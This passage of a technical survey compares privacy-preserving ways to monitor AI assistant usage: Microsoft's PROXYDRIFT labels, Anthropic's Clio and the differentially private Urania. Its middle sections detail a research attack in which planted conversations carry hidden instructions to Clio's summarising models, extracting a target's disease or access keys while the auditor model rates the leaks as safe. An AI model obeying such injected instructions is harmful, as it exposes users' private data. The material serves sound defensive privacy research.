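In PROXYDRIFT, the Microsoft scheme mentioned earlier, a language model fills in a fixed form after every session. Levit and colleagues describe a form with 21 dimensions, each with 4 to 25 possible values. The model fills in 17 of them, including the user's intent, subject, tone and urgency. Ordinary software measures the other four: length in characters and in words, language, and attached file types. Every label has a confidence score from 0 to 5. If the model's output breaks the rules of the form, the software describes the errors and prompts the model again, up to ten times.

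Only the completed form leaves the live environment, one for each session. Every day, scheduled programs count the values in each dimension and each pair of dimensions. Levit and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee for the forms or the counts. The forms don't contain the user's words, but a combination of labels can be rare. The 14 dimensions that take a single value allow about 20 billion combinations, so a long, frustrated request in Hindi for a legal spreadsheet may be the only one of its kind that day. A colleague who knew about the request and had access to the forms could find its form and read the remaining labels.

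Releasing only the daily counts would allow a formal privacy guarantee with little noise, because the 21 dimensions have 172 values in total. If each user's labels are weighted to add up to 1 in each dimension, one user changes the list of counts by a distance of at most √21, or about 4.6. At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, each count needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 49 users, or 0.02% of the 200,000 users in the example fleet. This noise would protect users from people who read the counts, but not from people who can see the forms.

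### The alignment score by hand

PROXYDRIFT compares two distributions over the values of one dimension. Let P be the distribution in production, O the distribution in a test set, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance is

JSD(P, O) = √[(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(O‖M)) / ln 2],

where KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ). It ranges from 0 to 1. Levit and colleagues chose it over total variation distance because it reacts strongly when a value is common in one distribution and missing from the other.

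Suppose that 70% of users in production ask for reports, 20% for spreadsheets and 10% for presentations, while the test set has 50%, 30% and 20%. The averages are 60%, 25% and 15%, the two KL terms are 0.0227 and 0.0211, and the distance is about 0.18. To judge whether this distance is large, PROXYDRIFT shuffles the test set's percentages among the three values and recomputes it. It uses 50,000 random shuffles, but three values have only six possible orders.

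| Test set's shares (reports, spreadsheets, presentations) | Distance from production |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (the real order) | 0.18 |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.22 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.35 |
| 30%, 20%, 50% | 0.41 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.44 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.47 |

The average distance is 0.34, so the alignment score is

a = max(0, 1 − 0.18/0.34) ≈ 0.48.

Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad, those from one third to two thirds average, and those above two thirds good. The test set in the example is therefore average.

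This shuffle corrects for chance in a different sense from the permutation test described earlier. The permutation test moves users between windows, but this shuffle moves whole percentages between values, so the score doesn't depend on the number of users and has no false-alarm rate. The score is also misleading for even distributions. If production is split 34%, 33% and 33% and the test set is split into exact thirds, shuffling the test set changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, although the distributions are almost identical.

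To combine the 21 scores, PROXYDRIFT takes a weighted average. Experts set the weights, and the system lowers them for dimensions that repeat information from others. It ranks the dimensions by weight times entropy, a measure of how varied their values are. For each dimension i, it adds up the shares of its entropy that each higher-ranked dimension j explains, and multiplies the weight by

gᵢ = max(0, 1 − 0.8 Σⱼ MI(i, j)/Hᵢ),

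where MI is mutual information and H is entropy. If length in words explains 90% of the entropy of length in characters, for example, the weight of the latter falls to 28% of its original value. The sum can count the same overlap more than once. A dimension that shares half its entropy with each of three others loses all its weight, even if part of what it records is new.

An average of 21 dimensions also hides local changes. With equal weights and no overlap, a fall from 1 to 0.3 in one dimension lowers the overall score only to 0.97, so an operator has to watch the individual scores too. Each individual score covers only one dimension, so none would detect the change in the earlier example, where chemistry and step-by-step instructions became linked while each stayed as common as before. The daily pair counts contain that information, but the alignment score uses pairs only to set the weights.

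### Results from production

Levit and colleagues compared one week of spreadsheet requests in April 2026 with three test sets. A set that Microsoft's staff assembled by hand scored 0.284. Synthetic requests that matched each dimension separately scored 0.897, and requests that also preserved links between dimensions scored 0.917. The simpler synthetic method routinely produced implausible combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone, so the small difference between the two synthetic sets confirms that combinations hardly affect the score.

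The mismatch affected measured quality. A language model graded the accuracy of the product's answers from 1 to 5, and the score was 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the synthetic one that matched production. A team relying on the old set would have overestimated how well the product served its users. These comparisons are all between production and a test set. Levit and colleagues report none between two periods or two deployments, though the same formula would apply.

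They checked the labels by having a model write three requests from each of 450 forms and then classifying those requests again. The average distance between original and recovered forms fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after they merged, split and redefined categories that the model confused. Rare emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty still tended to come back as neutral, so a monitor would underestimate a rise in a rare label. The check also cannot reveal errors that the writing and classifying steps share.

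The main advantage of labels is that they help engineers find what to fix. For questions about Excel files, the team added labels for whether an answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. All four groups had more dissatisfied users than average, though no difference reached two standard deviations. The engineers then found that their software had been dropping formulas and filter settings before the file reached the model. Restoring this information fixed 8 of 20 sampled failures. But the team added these labels only because someone had suspected that such features mattered.

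### Clio's clusters

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, has no fixed list of topics. Anthropic presents it as a way to discover patterns from the bottom up, in contrast to safety tests that depend on knowing what to look for. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

1. A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names or other personal details.
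2. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, with answers from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model, the auditor, rates each description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (entirely general). The system removes those rated 1 or 2.

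In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat, a public collection of chats, produced misleading categories on real traffic.

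Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes one such failure. If a model is asked what went wrong in a conversation and the question doesn't allow the answer "nothing", it names a problem every time, however small. The resulting clusters make problems look common. Monitoring would have a related difficulty if the operator changed the question or the model that answers it, since either change could look like a shift in usage.

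Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before sharing it and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program because the description repeated distinctive phrases from it. Anthropic notes that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count. For example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must be high. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose contracts and compliance boundaries are the main obstacle for a fleet-wide monitor.

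### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues asked whether someone who can only chat with the assistant and read the published summaries could learn a particular user's illness. Their attacker knows the user's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows Clio's minimum cluster size and which models it uses. The attacker cannot see any conversations but can open several accounts and plant conversations.

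If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. These contain hidden instructions for the first model to leave the text unchanged and for the summarising model to include medical history. If the target's conversation joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that may name the disease. Otherwise, the cluster is too small to appear. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to protect users, to learn whether the target is in the cluster.

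Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 real WildChat conversations with synthetic medical ones and attacked 100 of the synthetic ones, one at a time. A language model that guessed the disease from age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The table shows the results with four families of models running Clio. In the third column, the attacker always answers, guessing when the summaries reveal nothing. In the last column, the attacker answers only if a summary names a disease and matches the target.

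| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted cluster | Correct, guesses included | Attacker confident enough to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |

The confident answers were always correct with three of the families and correct 98.4% of the time with Qwen. The paper's headline figure of 65% matches the Qwen result. The comparable figure is 17% with Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions.

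The attack works less often on larger collections, because the target's conversation is more likely to join another cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of confident answers fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These answers were all still correct, so for the few users affected, the leak was as complete as in the small test.

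In a separate test on programming requests, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 conversations. Those conversations were easy to attack because each one asked the assistant to reproduce the key unchanged. In the other 44, Clio's first step had left the key out.

Clio's auditor detected none of the leaks when Annamalai and colleagues gave it the 163 descriptions from which they had confidently extracted a disease. It rated none of them 1 or 2 and gave more than half the top rating of 5. Replacing the auditor with a stronger model made no difference. The auditor's written reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. The high ratings follow from its instructions, which include a description of a user's suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5. An auditor that sees only the description cannot account for what a reader already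 knows about the person.

A stealthier version of the attack disguised each description as a harmless request for help with a paper. Age, gender or symptoms then appeared in at most 15% of the descriptions, but the attacker could still determine the disease from them. A human reviewer would have had little reason to remove these descriptions.

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. Outsiders learn which weeks a study covered only after it has ended, and each study uses a random sample, which is a strong defence. If a study includes one conversation in a thousand, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and there is still a 99.9% chance that the target's conversation is missing. Anthropic also requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, whereas the simulated version filtered only by the number of conversations.

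Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send very many conversations. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size, but an attacker who can plant 49 conversations may also be able to plant 499. Part of Anthropic's defence would also not apply to a continuous monitor such as PROXYDRIFT, which processes every session and so has no sampling that might leave out the target and no study dates to keep secret.

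Fixed labels prevent the most direct kind of leak, because a form with 172 possible values has no place for an access key. Annamalai and colleagues make the same point about a system at OpenAI, which sorts redacted chats with five classifiers of up to 333 labels each and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They argue that an attacker could still fill up a group with planted chats and subtract them from the published result, or recognise a user by a rare combination of labels, but they did not test either attack.

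### Summaries from keywords alone

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed a version of Clio with differential privacy. They object that Clio's protection depends on how well particular models follow instructions, which may change with the next version. In Urania, the final model never sees a conversation or a summary of one:

1. A language model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and an embedding model turns the sentence into a vector.
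2. A differentially private clustering algorithm computes a set of centres. Each conversation belongs to the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes who belongs where.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent.
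5. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords.

Planted instructions can still affect which keywords the model picks in step 4, but one conversation can change at most five counts by 1 each, and the noise covers that change. The last step uses only noisy results, so it causes no further privacy loss. If the steps that add noise use ε_c for the centres, ε_size for the sizes and ε_hist for the keyword counts, the whole procedure is differentially private with

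ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist,

and with the same δ as the clustering. Using many clusters doesn't increase the total, because each conversation belongs to only one.

The keyword list needs protection too, since a rare word on it could reveal that someone used that word. Liu and colleagues tried taking the list from public chats. They also tried selecting it privately by keeping only words whose noisy count across conversations exceeded a threshold and then having a model shorten the list.

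The noise mostly affects small clusters. With ε_hist = 1, each keyword count receives noise of scale 5. Among 200 keywords that nobody in a cluster used, the highest noisy count is typically about 25. A real keyword therefore needs to appear in more than about 25 of the sampled conversations to stand out reliably.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. The table shows how many of the simplified version's topics Urania recovered. The total ε includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for private keyword selection.

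| ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics recovered | Urania's summary preferred by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | No noise | None | 91% | Not tested |

The row without noise shows that writing from keywords loses relatively little. Most of the loss comes from the noise, especially in the clustering. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest, as the algorithm placed many centres far from any conversation. Even the first step, from a total ε of 17 to 14, removed 11% of the clusters and more than a third of the recovered topics. This is a serious fault in a monitor, since a new kind of use usually begins as a small cluster.

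The last column makes the summaries look better than they are. When a language model scored summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues show an example in which a conversation about whether the assistant speaks Russian was placed under AI applications and open-source technology, perhaps because the list had no keyword for Russian. They suspect human readers would notice such losses more than the model did.

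The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so even at the strictest setting, a user with 50 conversations has a total ε of 250 in the worst case. Liu and colleagues leave user-level privacy to future work.

An operator who only wants to detect a shift could have the fleet compute its cluster centres once, from public chats, and use the privacy budget only to publish the noisy size of each cluster every week. With one conversation per user and ε = 1, the noise in each size has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the size of a 50-user cluster varies by about 7 by chance. The drawback is that a new topic would appear only as growth in the nearest old cluster.

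### Urania under attack

Liu and colleagues tested privacy by checking whether a detector could identify from the summaries if one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. The detector's AUC was 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21. With only 200 runs, chance could explain the difference. The detector found so little because it did not influence the summaries, but an attacker could defeat the design by planting conversations.

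Annamalai and colleagues ran their stronger attack on a simplified version of Urania, with a public keyword list that included every disease. The table shows how often the attacker's confident answers were right.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

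At ε = 25, noise often put an unrelated disease among a cluster's keywords, so the attacker could no longer trust the summary. The formal guarantee at that level is nearly meaningless, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 70 billion. The drop in precision therefore might not hold for a better attack. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values of ε for comparison with Clio's auditor and describe them as inadequate for real use.

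### What labels and activations can each detect

Labels show directly what has changed. If the share of legal requests doubles, an operator can see that from the alarm itself, whereas a shift in 256 projected activations has to be interpreted with a probe, example prompts or sparse features. But a fixed set of labels can capture only differences its designers anticipated, so a new type of request goes under "other" or the closest existing label. Clio's clusters are more flexible, though they still reflect only the question the model answered about each conversation.

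Activations may reflect a change that nobody has defined a label for, including one in how the model processes a request. If a faulty update alters the model's internal state but not yet its answers, a test on activations could detect the change, while a labelling model that reads only the text could not. A harmless update could also shift the activations while users behave as before. Stable labels from an unchanged labelling model would then suggest that users did not cause the shift. Operators can therefore use each method to help explain the other's alarms.

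A label can detect very small changes in a known pattern of use. If the form has a label for the pattern that, again, doubles from 200 to 400 of the fleet's 200,000 users, the increase is about four standard deviations, given noise of 49 users and ordinary chance variation. The average of 256 projected numbers could only just detect the same change under the most favourable assumptions.

The label loses this advantage if the labelling model makes mistakes. If it wrongly applies the label to 1% of other users, it adds 2,000 false cases to the 200 real ones, and the increase falls to about three standard deviations. If an update to the model raises the error rate from 1% to 1.1%, the count goes up by 200 even if usage hasn't changed.

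Labels also take more compute than probe scores, because a language model has to read each conversation again. Labelling only a sample of conversations reduces the compute needed but makes rare patterns harder to see.

None of these studies of labels and summaries tested activations on the same shift, so the comparison relies on reasoning and on evidence from other data. If language models behave like the image classifiers studied by Arnal and colleagues, labels should be enough to detect changes in topic, and activations should help most with changes that don't affect the topic labels.

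A direct test would replay stored conversations through one model and introduce known changes: more requests on a labelled topic, requests of a kind the form doesn't cover, and a fine-tuned version of the model with the same users. Both methods would need the same false-alarm rate, number of users and user-level ε.
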